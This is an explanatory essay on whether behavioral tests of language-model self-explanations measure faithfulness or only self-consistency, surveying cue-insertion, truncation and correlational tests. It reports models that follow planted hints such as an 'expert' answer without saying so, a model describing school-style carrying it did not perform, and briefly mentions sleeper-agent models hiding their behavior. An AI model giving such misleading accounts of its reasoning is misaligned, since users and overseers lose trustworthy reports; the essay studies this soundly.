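# Do Behavioral Tests of AI Explanations Measure Faithfulness or Only Self-Consistency?

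## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question and also write a self-explanation, which is an account in ordinary language of why it gave that answer. People read self-explanations to find out why a system went wrong, to look for bias, or to decide whether to rely on an answer. These uses all assume that the stated reason has something to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. They have built a range of tests for faithfulness, most of which change a model's input and compare its outputs, but they disagree about whether such tests can measure faithfulness at all.

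Suppose a model is asked which of these planets has the shortest year, (A) Venus, (B) Mercury or (C) Mars. The right answer is Mercury, but a sentence before the question states that a domain expert has reviewed it and concluded that the answer is (A). The model answers (A). When the user asks why, it writes that Venus is close to the Sun and so completes its orbit quickly, and it doesn't mention the expert. The planet question is made up for illustration, but the sentence about the expert comes from an experiment in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026). The experiment followed each answer with the prompt "Why did you choose (X)? Because" and found that models usually went along with the expert and seldom said so.

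One way to test whether nearness to the Sun was the real reason is to delete the expert's sentence and ask again. If the model now answers (B), the sentence made the difference, and the explanation left out something that mattered. But this result doesn't show how the sentence affected the answer and the explanation. The model may have picked (A) because of the expert and then composed a reason from scratch, or the expert's view may also have shaped that reason without being mentioned. Eftekharizadeh points out that these two processes can produce the same transcript. The explanation could also be partly right. If the expert's sentence worked by making the model give more weight to Venus's nearness to the Sun, then the stated reason played a part and the explanation is merely incomplete.

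### How a model produces an answer and then a reason

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which its developers fix during training. To continue a text, the model converts the text so far into lists of numbers and combines these with the weights, layer after layer. The intermediate results are called activations. One such calculation, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The model picks one of these words or pieces, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

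In the planet case, the model produces "(A)" in one pass. The user then asks "why?", and the model produces the explanation piece by piece over dozens more passes, using the same weights. These later passes can also draw on activations from the earlier text, including the expert's sentence, so the model may well contain the information a truthful explanation would need. But nothing in the procedure guarantees that it uses this information. It can generate a fluent reason for choosing Venus from just the question and the letter (A), much as a student can justify an answer copied from a neighbor.

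A post-hoc explanation is one that a model writes after its answer, while a chain of thought is reasoning text that it writes before answering. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, expresses the difference in conditional probabilities. Given an input *x*, a model that writes a post-hoc explanation *z* first draws its answer *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*) and then draws *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*). A model that writes a chain of thought *r* first draws *r* from *p*(*r* | *x*) and then draws *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*).

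A post-hoc explanation cannot have influenced the answer because it did not exist when the model answered. A chain of thought may have influenced the answer, but the input *x* is still present when the model answers, so the model may reach (A) from the expert's sentence whatever the reasoning text contains. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of models that reason at length before answering, used a similar cue saying that a Stanford professor believes a wrong option.

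### Faithful and plausible

Most of this literature uses the definition from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), in which a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The paper contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to human readers. The explanation about Venus is plausible because Venus is close to the Sun, and planets close to the Sun have short years.

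An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. If a model reasons in an alien way, a faithful explanation might strike everyone as bizarre, so an odd explanation can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the model is odd. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is the dangerous combination. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the program reached its prediction. If it doesn't, the judge would arguably have been better off with no explanation.

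Language models make this worse because their training rewards coherent, helpful-sounding text. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) review studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. They also note that an explanation can faithfully describe the bad reasoning behind a wrong answer. For example, "I went with the expert" would have been a poor reason for choosing Venus, but quite possibly an accurate explanation of the choice.

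An explanation that helps users isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights the words supposedly responsible for each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve. Yet because the system picks the highlights at random, they give no information about which words the model relied on.

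### Why there is no answer key

In most of machine learning, researchers check a method against cases where they already know the right result. To check faithfulness this way, they would need a set of answers, each with a true account of how the model reached it.

People cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspection. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human raters can say whether an explanation sounds right, but that measures its plausibility. Better raters would not solve the problem. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, the paper that started the dispute over these tests, observe that nobody knows how seven billion parameters (weights) interact to turn one input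 into one prediction.

Explanations that people have written in advance do not help measure faithfulness. For the planet question, a human annotator would write that Mercury is nearest to the Sun. That supports the correct answer, but the model gave a different one, and an explanation method has to work for wrong answers as well as right ones. Even when the model answers correctly, the annotator has recorded a person's reason for choosing Mercury, which may not be the model's. A model that chose Mercury because an expert said so would score badly if it gave that reason and well if it cited the astronomy instead.

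Experimenters can learn part of what caused a model's answers by planting a cause themselves. If they insert the expert's sentence and the answers change, they know at least one thing that influenced them. This makes the expert case appealing, and many of the tests rely on some version of it. But the experimenters have identified only an influence they chose, which tells them much less than knowing the whole process that produced the answers.

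### Three assumptions that stand in for the missing key

Researchers have no answer key to check explanations against, so they have had to infer faithfulness from what they can observe. Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed their methods and found that the methods rely on three assumptions, which are usually unstated.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Suppose two models give identical answers to every question about planets. Under this assumption, they also reason identically, so a method that explains one model by the planets' distances from the Sun and the other by the lengths of their names must be unfaithful. The assumption also implies that if an explanation can be applied as a rule, the rule should give the model's answer. If a model picks Venus from three options that include Mercury, the explanation "choose the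 planet closest to the Sun" fails because the rule gives Mercury. When an explanation is too loose to apply mechanically, researchers have asked people to read the input and the explanation and say what the model decided.

The *prediction assumption* holds that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if it reasons about them in much the same way. Suppose a model answers "Venus" when asked which planet has the shortest year, and again when "shortest year" is changed to "quickest orbit". Its reasoning should be the same both times, so if the explanation cites nearness to the Sun the first time and the planet's size the second, something is wrong with the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the assumption is more useful for refuting than for confirming. A single pair of inputs can refute an explanation method, but confirming one would take a very large number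 of pairs, perhaps the whole space of possible inputs.

The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. It underlies heat maps, which explain an answer by coloring each word by its importance. If a heat map marks the expert's sentence as decisive, deleting that sentence should change the answer, while deleting the words marked as unimportant should not. Independence means that the expert's sentence favors (A) equally strongly whatever the options are, which is hard to believe if (A) is a planet in one version of the question and a fruit in another.

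Jacovi and Goldberg were describing assumptions that the field already made. They left it to others to discuss whether the assumptions are valid, and they expressly declined to endorse linearity. They were also writing before self-explanations by chatbots became common, and mainly about heat maps and separate components that developers train to produce explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues find that the methods researchers now apply to self-explanations still rely on these assumptions, and argue that the assumptions do not hold for self-explanations.

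These assumptions matter because each one links a model's predictions, which anyone can record, to its reasoning, which nobody has observed. If the assumption holds, evidence about outputs is also evidence about faithfulness, but if it doesn't, a test can work as designed and still fail to measure faithfulness.

### What the definition leaves open

Jacovi and Goldberg's definition also leaves the level of detail open. It requires an explanation to represent the model's reasoning process accurately, but one could describe the same run of the program as several billion multiplications, as the activity of a few components, as a weighing of two considerations, or as deference to an expert, and all four descriptions might be true. This difficulty would remain even if someone could watch every activation in the model. Jacovi and Goldberg raise it themselves when they ask what a model's reasoning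 process is and how one could compare two such processes.

Later work fills the gap in different ways, which changes how the Venus explanation is judged. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to mention the true causal factors behind the decision. The Venus explanation fails because it leaves out the expert, who was such a factor, and adding "and an expert said so" would largely fix it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) is stricter, requiring an explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate to one another. The Venus explanation would then also have to say whether the expert's view overrode the astronomy or only tipped the balance.

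*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticizes the 2020 framework for leaving its operational details under-specified and proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. Someone who had read only the explanation about nearness to the Sun would not guess that the model switches to Mars when the expert does. This counts against the explanation, though the same reader might predict the model's behavior fairly well when no expert is present.

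Some accounts of faithfulness are more permissive. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) allows a faithful explanation to report what a model computes in any terms, so whoever writes the explanation chooses the level of description. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a cue. In one of its examples, a model received a hint and then stretched the phrase "electrical path" to mean a physical path that must stay clear. The model didn't mention the hint, but its effect is visible in the reasoning.

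Part of this disagreement is about terminology. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, use "faithfulness" for a self-report that matches the model's behavior and "grounding" for a report that arises from the process it describes. If a model described its own behavior correctly by a lucky guess, the report would be faithful by their definition but not by Jacovi and Goldberg's. Part of the disagreement is substantive, however. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that rival conceptions of faithfulness differ over which kinds of facts about the model an explanation has to match, and therefore over what counts as evidence. Two researchers who differ in this way could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the explanation is faithful.

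The definition also leaves open how close the match must be. Any explanation short enough to read loses information, so for some inputs it will deviate from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn" and that looking for counterexamples to it is unproductive, because there will always be some. They call instead for a graded notion, under which a method could be faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs, and they leave it to the field to work out the formal details. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the margin explicit in its definition by requiring an explanation's importance scores to predict the effects of specified interventions to within a tolerance ξ. Someone still has to choose ξ, and a parole hearing presumably requires a different value than a film recommendation.

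Researchers disagree about how much the looseness of the definition matters. Parcalabescu and Frank accept the 2020 definition and admit that it is unclear how far the parameters behind an answer and those behind its explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful, but they consider the definition precise enough for their purpose. They argue that a reasoning process, whatever it turns out to be, lies inside the model, while existing tests compare only the model's outputs. This raises the question of whether such tests reveal anything about the process that produced an answer, or only whether the model's outputs agree with one another.

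## How the behavioral tests work and what each one compares

In each of the disputed tests, an experimenter records a model's answer and explanation, changes some text, runs the model again and compares the results. The tests differ in which text the experimenter changes, what the experimenter examines afterwards, and the assumption behind calling an explanation unfaithful when the results differ. The original versions date from 2023 and their main results are for models that are now long out of date, but researchers still use the procedures.

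### Changing the question

The smallest change these tests make to an input is adding one word. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) gave models two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and asked whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the experimenters added "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis, the model switched to "contradiction", which is correct because the man's suit is black. Its new explanation was "A man is not a tall person." This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

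If inserting the words *W* changes the answer, the test counts the explanation *e*′ of the new answer as unfaithful when it contains none of those words (*W* ∩ *e*′ = ∅). Insertions that leave the answer unchanged don't affect the score.

Atanasova and colleagues trained a second network to propose insertions that would change a model's answer, and also tried inserting random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. Later studies mostly used only the random words. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did so because the second network has to be retrained for every combination of model and dataset.

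The main result from 2023 is a failure rate of 59 percent on CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions. The experimenters found an insertion that changed the answer for 67 percent of the questions, and in 88 percent of those cases the explanation left out the inserted words. A question counted as a failure if the search found an insertion that changed the answer and went unmentioned, so a longer search could have produced a higher rate. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading the figure as an overall estimate of unfaithfulness. They tested a pair of small T5 networks, one of which wrote an explanation while the other read it and answered, a setup quite different from a chatbot explaining its own answer.

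The verdict depends on the assumption that an explanation should mention any word that changes the answer. Atanasova and colleagues concede that an inserted word might instead shift the model's focus to another part of the sentence, which then decides the answer. They presume that the explanation should mention the word even then, and they conjecture that such cases are rare. They also used a simple string search to detect mentions, which would miss paraphrases. To check, one author read 800 cases and found no paraphrases of inserted words.

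The same researchers devised a second kind of check, which builds a new input from the model's explanation. If the stated reasons led to the answer, they should be enough to produce it again. In one case, the premise described people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis was that they were having a chat before going in to work. The model answered "neutral", explaining that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. The researchers turned that explanation into a new premise, "People are talking", and a new hypothesis, "They are having a chat." The model now answered "entailment". The explanation fails the test because, by its reasoning, the answer should still have been "neutral".

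This works only where explanations follow a predictable pattern. For the sentence pairs, the researchers used templates such as "X is the same as Y", and for CoS-E they found no way to rebuild inputs. On ComVE, where a model picks which of two sentences defies common sense, they replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation, and up to 40 percent of explanations failed. For the sentence pairs, the highest failure rate in their results table was 9.7 percent of all cases. But they could rebuild an input for only about 40 percent of the cases, so the failure rate among usable explanations was closer to a quarter.

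### Planting a wrong answer

An inserted adjective can change the right answer, as "blue" did. Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, instead used cues that give a model no good reason to change its answer. The expert's sentence in the planet example is a cue of this kind. Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate the method with the factorial 3!, which is 1 × 2 × 3. A model choosing between (A) 3 and (B) 6 reasons its way to 6. When the question adds that the suggested answer is (A), the model writes "3! = 3" and chooses (A). Turpin and colleagues also used worked examples in which the answer was always (A), and edits that led the model to rely on stereotypes. The reasoning counts as unfaithful if the cue changes the answer and the reasoning contains no acknowledgment of this, such as "because you suggested A".

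*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes the 2023 finding that such cues significantly shifted the models' answers, though the models did not mention them in their reasoning.

Because the cue favors a particular wrong answer, the experimenter can see which answer it pushed the model toward, and an explanation that omits the cue hides a bad reason for the answer. This makes the test more relevant to oversight than one that inserts random adjectives. It also takes more work, because someone has to read the reasoning to decide whether it acknowledges the cue, and the experimenter has to know the right answers to suggest wrong ones. Parcalabescu and Frank add that it is unclear whether models recognize the cues, and that nobody should expect a model to report a cue it has not recognized.

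### Changing the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the chain of thought and left the question unchanged. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model, trained on human feedback to act as an assistant, on eight multiple-choice tasks. For each question they collected 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences each.

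In one edit, truncation, the experimenters cut each chain of reasoning before the first sentence and then after each sentence in turn, and had the model answer from what remained. If the model gave the same answer with no reasoning as with the full chain, the reasoning made no difference to that answer.

The experimenters also had another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30 percent of an invented people called the Huhulians own a television, and 24 percent of those own at least four. In its original reasoning, the model multiplied the two and got 7.2 percent, which was option (D). When 24 was changed to 20, the model got 6 percent, which was not among the options, and settled on 4.67 percent. The changed answer shows that the model was using the text, whereas an unchanged answer would have been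 evidence that it was not.

How often the reasoning changed the answer depended heavily on the task. In these 2023 experiments, the chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 percent on three sets of school science questions. Lanham and colleagues meant each test to rule out a single kind of failure and did not treat either as proof. They note that reasoning can be unfaithful even when it affects the answer, and that reasoning produced after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful.

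For two further edits, the experimenters measured accuracy over a whole task rather than changes in individual answers. In the first, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether models gain merely from the extra computation that a longer text allows. The dots did not raise accuracy. If they had, the model would have been doing useful work that its reasoning text did not reveal. In the second, they had a model reword the reasoning, in case the original wording carried information that human readers could not see. Accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence against such hidden information.

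Later users applied both edits to individual answers to judge whether the reasoning was faithful. In the version that Zaman and Srivastava describe, reasoning is unfaithful if the answer stays the same when dots replace the reasoning, or if the answer changes when the reasoning is paraphrased. Suppose a model gets a science question right with its reasoning, with dots instead, and with nothing at all. In the 2023 study, this pattern was evidence against hidden computation, but under the later rule it makes the reasoning unfaithful.

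The table below gives the dots and the paraphrase in their later form.

| Test | What changes | What the experimenter compares | What counts as failure | What the verdict assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edit | A word or phrase enters the question | Answers before and after; the new explanation with the inserted words | The answer changes and the explanation omits the words | A word that changes the answer belongs in the explanation |
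| Rebuilt input | The stated reasons become the question | The original answer with the answer to the rebuilt question | The answer changes | The stated reasons suffice without the rest of the question |
| Biasing feature | A cue favors a wrong answer | Answers with and without the cue; the reasoning with the cue | The answer changes and the reasoning omits the cue | The model recognizes the cue and could report it |
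| Truncation | The reasoning stops early | Answers from partial and full reasoning | The answer stays the same | Faithful reasoning influences the answer |
| Added mistake | One sentence of the reasoning becomes false | Answers from original and altered reasoning | The answer stays the same | A model that uses its reasoning will follow the mistake |
| Filler | Dots replace the reasoning | Answers with reasoning and with dots | The answer stays the same | The model needs the reasoning to reach its answer |
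| Paraphrase | The wording of the reasoning changes | Answers from original and reworded reasoning | The answer changes | The rewording keeps the content |

### Describing a decision and taking part in it

A test that checks whether an explanation mentions a word inserted into the input and a test that cuts the explanation short are meant to measure different properties. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) call these *explanatory faithfulness* and *causal faithfulness*. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the model's decision-making process. It has causal faithfulness if the answer also depends on the reasoning text. A post-hoc explanation, which is written after the answer is chosen, can therefore have explanatory faithfulness but not causal faithfulness.

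Suppose that before answering the planet question, a model writes "the expert says (A), so I choose (A)", but would have followed the expert anyway. This text describes the decision accurately, but it would fail a truncation test because cutting it doesn't change the answer. Now suppose the expert's sentence leads the model to write a paragraph about the short orbit of Venus, and the model chooses (A) because of that paragraph. Editing the paragraph changes the answer, but the text would fail a biasing-feature test because it doesn't mention the expert.

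Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for measuring the properties separately. As models become more capable, they may solve more tasks without written reasoning, so their answers may not depend on the text even when it is accurate. Models might also come to use words differently from people, in which case their answers would depend on text that misleads human readers.

Papers don't always give the same test the same label. Siegel and colleagues list both the Turpin and the Lanham experiments under causal faithfulness. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, which shares three authors with their paper, also puts Turpin's there but puts Lanham's under explanatory faithfulness. Based on the procedures, explanatory seems the more natural label for Turpin's experiments and causal for Lanham's, since Turpin and colleagues edited the question and checked whether the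 explanation mentioned the edit, whereas Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed.

### Counting the words that made no difference

The counterfactual test scores only insertions that change the model's answer. Siegel and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a model can therefore get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation. The copy always contains the word that changed the answer, and the test doesn't penalize it for including words that had no effect. They also objected to treating influence as all or nothing. An edit that moves an answer's probability from 49 to 51 percent can count as influential, while one that moves it from 1 to 49 percent may not, even though its effect is much larger.

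Their repair, the correlational counterfactual test or CCT, measures influence by how far the edit shifts the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. If *P* is the set of probabilities before the edit and *Q* the set after it, the shift is the total variation distance:

TVD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

In one example, the premise has four horses pulling a carriage and the hypothesis is "The horses are scrawny." Adding the word "joyous" to describe the horses in the premise lowered the model's probability for "neutral" from 75.0 to 4.9 percent and raised "contradiction" from 23.6 to 94.4 percent, while "entailment" stayed at 0.1 percent. The size of the shift is half the sum of the absolute differences, or about 0.70. The model explained that the horses are joyous and so not scrawny, which scores 1 because it mentions the added word. Without the word, it would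 have scored 0. The experimenters repeat this over many edits, and the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) score is the correlation between the shifts and the mention scores. It is positive when explanations mention influential words more often than other words, and 0 when there is no relationship.

For Llama 2 70B, the largest model in the 2024 study, the plain test found less unfaithfulness on a set of commonsense questions called ECQA (24.1 percent) than on the sentence pairs (29.3 percent). The repaired test reversed that ranking, with correlations of 0.083 for ECQA and 0.411 for the sentence pairs. The ECQA explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned influential words mainly because they mentioned so many words.

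The CCT requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed the Phi-CCT, which records only whether the answer changed, as the plain test does, but keeps the CCT's use of correlation. Across the paper's experiments, the Phi-CCT accounted for 92 percent of the variance in the CCT, while the plain test accounted for 9 percent.

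Suppose an experimenter makes 100 edits with these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Answer unchanged | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The plain test uses only the first row and gives a score of 10 out of 20, or 50 percent. The phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, uses all four cells:

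φ = (10 × 70 − 10 × 10) / √(20 × 80 × 20 × 80) = 600 / 1600 = 0.375

If a model instead mentions inserted words at random, half the time, it mentions 10 of the 20 words that changed the answer and 40 of the 80 that did not. The plain score is again 50 percent, but phi is 0 because the mentions are unrelated to which words changed the answer.

A model that repeats every inserted word mentions all 20 of the influential words and all 80 of the others, so it scores 100 percent on the plain test. The "not mentioned" column is empty, so the numerator of phi is 20 × 0 − 0 × 80 = 0, and the denominator is also 0 because one of the totals under the root is 0. Phi is undefined because a correlation needs both quantities to vary, and the mentions never do. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* sets the value to zero by convention. Either way, the model gets no credit for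 copying. Siegel and colleagues (2025) call a metric α-gameable if some model can score α on it while its mentions are statistically independent of influence. By this definition, the plain test is 1-gameable, and the CCT and Phi-CCT are at most 0-gameable.

Correlation also has a weakness, because it depends on how often edits change the answer. In the worked example, the model mentions half of the influential words and one in eight of the others. Suppose it keeps these habits but only 1.4 percent of edits change its answer, which was the rate for a Qwen model on ComVE in the 2025 study. Phi then falls from 0.375 to about 0.13 because mentions of other words now far outnumber mentions of influential ones, even though the explanations are no worse. To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues also proposed F-AUROC. They ask a model for explanations of several lengths, plot the share of influential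 words it mentions against the share of other words it mentions, and take the area under the curve, where 0.5 means the mentions are uninformative and 1 is perfect.

The correlational scores also support the claim that an explanation can reflect a decision without influencing it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applied a version of the CCT to models that answer questions about images. Explanations written after the answer averaged 0.303 on one dataset and 0.264 on the other, compared with 0.200 and 0.129 for chains of thought. They scored higher for every model on both datasets, although they cannot have influenced any answer. However, the experiment was an initial feasibility test, and the 2024 results on text were mixed, with chains of thought scoring higher on ComVE at all three model sizes.

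Model size also seems to affect the two kinds of faithfulness differently. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models in 2025 and found that larger ones scored higher on every measure they considered. Lanham and colleagues had found that, on seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175 billion. The studies used different models and tasks, but their results are compatible, because a stronger model might mention the right factors more often and still need its written reasoning less.

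A model could also get a high correlation without accurately recounting its own decision. Siegel and colleagues note that on ordinary commonsense tasks, the reason a person would give is often the one that leads to the right answer. A competent model trained to produce human-sounding explanations could therefore name the right factors just by giving the reasons a person would give. Their scoring is also crude, because it counts a mention whenever the inserted word appears. An explanation that calls the word irrelevant gets the same credit as one that calls it decisive.

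### Outputs against outputs

In all of these tests, the experimenter controls some of the text that goes into the model, and everything else in the comparison is the model's output. The counterfactual and biasing tests compare two answers and then check whether an explanation mentions a particular word or cue. The tests that rebuild the input or edit the reasoning compare only answers, because the explanation is now part of the input. The CCT also uses probabilities, which give finer detail about the same outputs.

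None of the tests examines the activations or weights that produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues called this a key limitation of their own study. They wrote that they could not know whether the chain of thought was faithful to the model's real reasoning, because they had no separate way to find out what that reasoning was.

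## The case that these tests measure only self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the limitation Lanham and colleagues acknowledged in their study undermines every test of this kind. They say that comparing a model's outputs measures self-consistency, which is whether an explanation agrees with the model's other outputs, and that researchers should not call the result faithfulness. They say the same of their own measure, CC-SHAP.

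### The argument

Parcalabescu and Frank make their case in a few paragraphs of prose. Set out as premises and conclusions, it runs as follows:

1. An explanation is faithful only if it accurately represents the process inside the model that produced the answer.
2. The tests observe only what the model outputs when it receives various inputs.
3. Different internal processes can produce the same outputs.
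4. Therefore, a model can pass the tests even if its explanation misdescribes the process that produced its answer.
5. Therefore, a pass shows that the model "keeps its story straight", and doesn't show that the explanation is faithful.

Suppose two models give identical answers and explanations for every possible input, but only one works the way its explanations describe. A test that uses only outputs has the same data for both models, so it must give them the same score. Since only one model's explanations are faithful, the score can't measure faithfulness. Adding more questions wouldn't help, because the two models agree on all of them.

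Such a pair would violate the model assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, which is that identical predictions imply identical reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank in effect reject this assumption. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that it is hard even to apply to language models, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input.

Small networks show that the assumption can fail, at least for final answers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add numbers on a dial with 59 positions, where 58 + 3 = 2. Many of the networks learned to place the numbers around a circle but used the circle in different ways. Some added the two numbers' angles, much as adding three hours to ten o'clock gives one o'clock. Others took the midpoint between the two numbers and found which slice of the circle it fell in. Both methods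 give the right sums, and small changes to a network's design or starting weights could change which one it learned.

Parcalabescu and Frank apply the same reasoning within a single model. They argue that the process that produces an answer may differ from the one that produces its explanation, and that the two "may not even share parameters". A standard language model uses the same weights in every forward pass, so this is best read as a claim about which weights affect the result. They also raise the possibility of a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until it encounters some trigger. Such a model could give consistent explanations that hide what it is doing.

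Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, because a model writes an explanation in the same way as any other text. The self-consistency argument requires only that the processes producing an answer and its explanation can differ while the outputs agree. The stronger claim is less secure. Eftekharizadeh looked for signs that explanations draw on the internal causes of answers, and concluded that the experiments left the matter unresolved.

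Parcalabescu and Frank also argue that any pass is provisional, because a model that has been consistent so far may be inconsistent on an edit that nobody has tried. They give an example from the task of judging whether one sentence entails another. Researchers took some time to notice that trained systems could often give the right answer from the second sentence alone, because of biases in the dataset. Until someone removed the first sentence, the systems seemed to be comparing the two. They note that a chatbot user usually can't wait that long for a verdict on one explanation.

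They conclude that self-consistency is "a necessary, but not sufficient test for faithfulness". On this view, every faithful explanation would pass, but so would some unfaithful ones. Whether consistency is necessary is a separate dispute.

### A model that adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports what looks like a real case of a consistent but inaccurate explanation. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model the company released in 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method children learn at school.

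To find out what the model had done, the researchers built a replacement model, which imitates the original using millions of units called features. Many features respond to something a person can recognize, such as a number that ends in 9. The researchers could then trace which features influenced which others and draw a graph of the steps from the question to the answer.

The graph showed the model using separate pathways at the same time. One estimated the sum's rough size, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. Another computed the final digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model could get the right answer without carrying.

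The explanation is therefore partly right. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit, apparently from a memorized table of one-digit sums, as many people do. But the graph shows no step where it carries a 1 or adds 3, 5 and 1. The researchers also traced the answer "95" in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found the same features, so the model had not switched to the school method there. They suggest that the mismatch comes from training, because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to do sums through direct adjustments to its weights.

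The graph describes the replacement model, so it offers only hypotheses about Claude, which the researchers then tested by changing activations in Claude itself. In one test, Claude was completing a journal citation in which the final digit of the year depended on the same 6-and-9 feature. When the researchers swapped in a feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model used these features to work out final digits. But the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then they captured a small fraction of what the model was doing, so they could have missed a carry step.

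A researcher could also make the opposite mistake and find a carry that isn't there. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of analyzing models' internals, includes a search for a carry in a Llama model. A signal in the middle layers that first looked like a carry was probably the tens digit of the answer, because the two always went together in the examples used.

If the graph is right and the model didn't carry a 1, would the behavioral tests catch the error? The answers below come from reasoning about the tests' procedures, not from experiments.

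- **Counterfactual edit.** If the experimenter changes 59 to 58, the answer should become 94. The model would presumably explain that 6 and 8 make 14 and that it carried the 1. This mentions the changed digit, so the explanation passes.
- **Correlational test.** Changing a digit changes the answer, and the explanation mentions the digits. Adding "please" to the question changes nothing, and the explanation doesn't mention it. The explanation should therefore get a high score.
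- **Rebuilt input.** If the experimenter asks the model to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1, the model should get 95 again. The explanation passes.
- **Biasing feature.** A sentence saying that an expert got 85 probably wouldn't change the model's answer to such an easy sum, and the test finds a failure only when the answer changes.

The truncation and added-mistake tests don't apply, because the model wrote its explanation after answering. If it had written the same steps first, they would probably fail the truncation test, since the model can reach 95 without writing anything. But an accurate description of the two pathways would fail for the same reason, so the test wouldn't distinguish the true account from the false one.

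The inaccurate explanation passes because the school method and the model's method give the same answer whenever both work properly. The explanation would also help a reader predict the model's answers to other sums, which counts in its favor under the proposal in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

The two methods might still differ in their mistakes. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. Such mistakes are always too low and occur only in sums that need a carry. A model that combines a rough estimate with a final digit could also be ten too high, and could get sums wrong that need no carry. It should make the most mistakes when its estimate falls midway between two candidates, as 90 does between 85 and 95. An experimenter could look for these patterns using outputs alone, but would first have to think of the alternative method, which is much easier after seeing the graph.

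### What follows from not looking inside

Parcalabescu and Frank write that nobody can judge whether self-explanations are faithful "unless we look under their hood". They also describe the existing tests as giving no insight into a model's inner reasoning. Statements like these could support any of three claims:

- The tests do not *define* faithfulness. Passing them is not what it means for an explanation to be faithful.
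- The tests do not *prove* faithfulness. An unfaithful explanation can pass.
- The tests carry *no information* about faithfulness. A pass or a failure gives no reason to revise one's estimate of whether an explanation is faithful.

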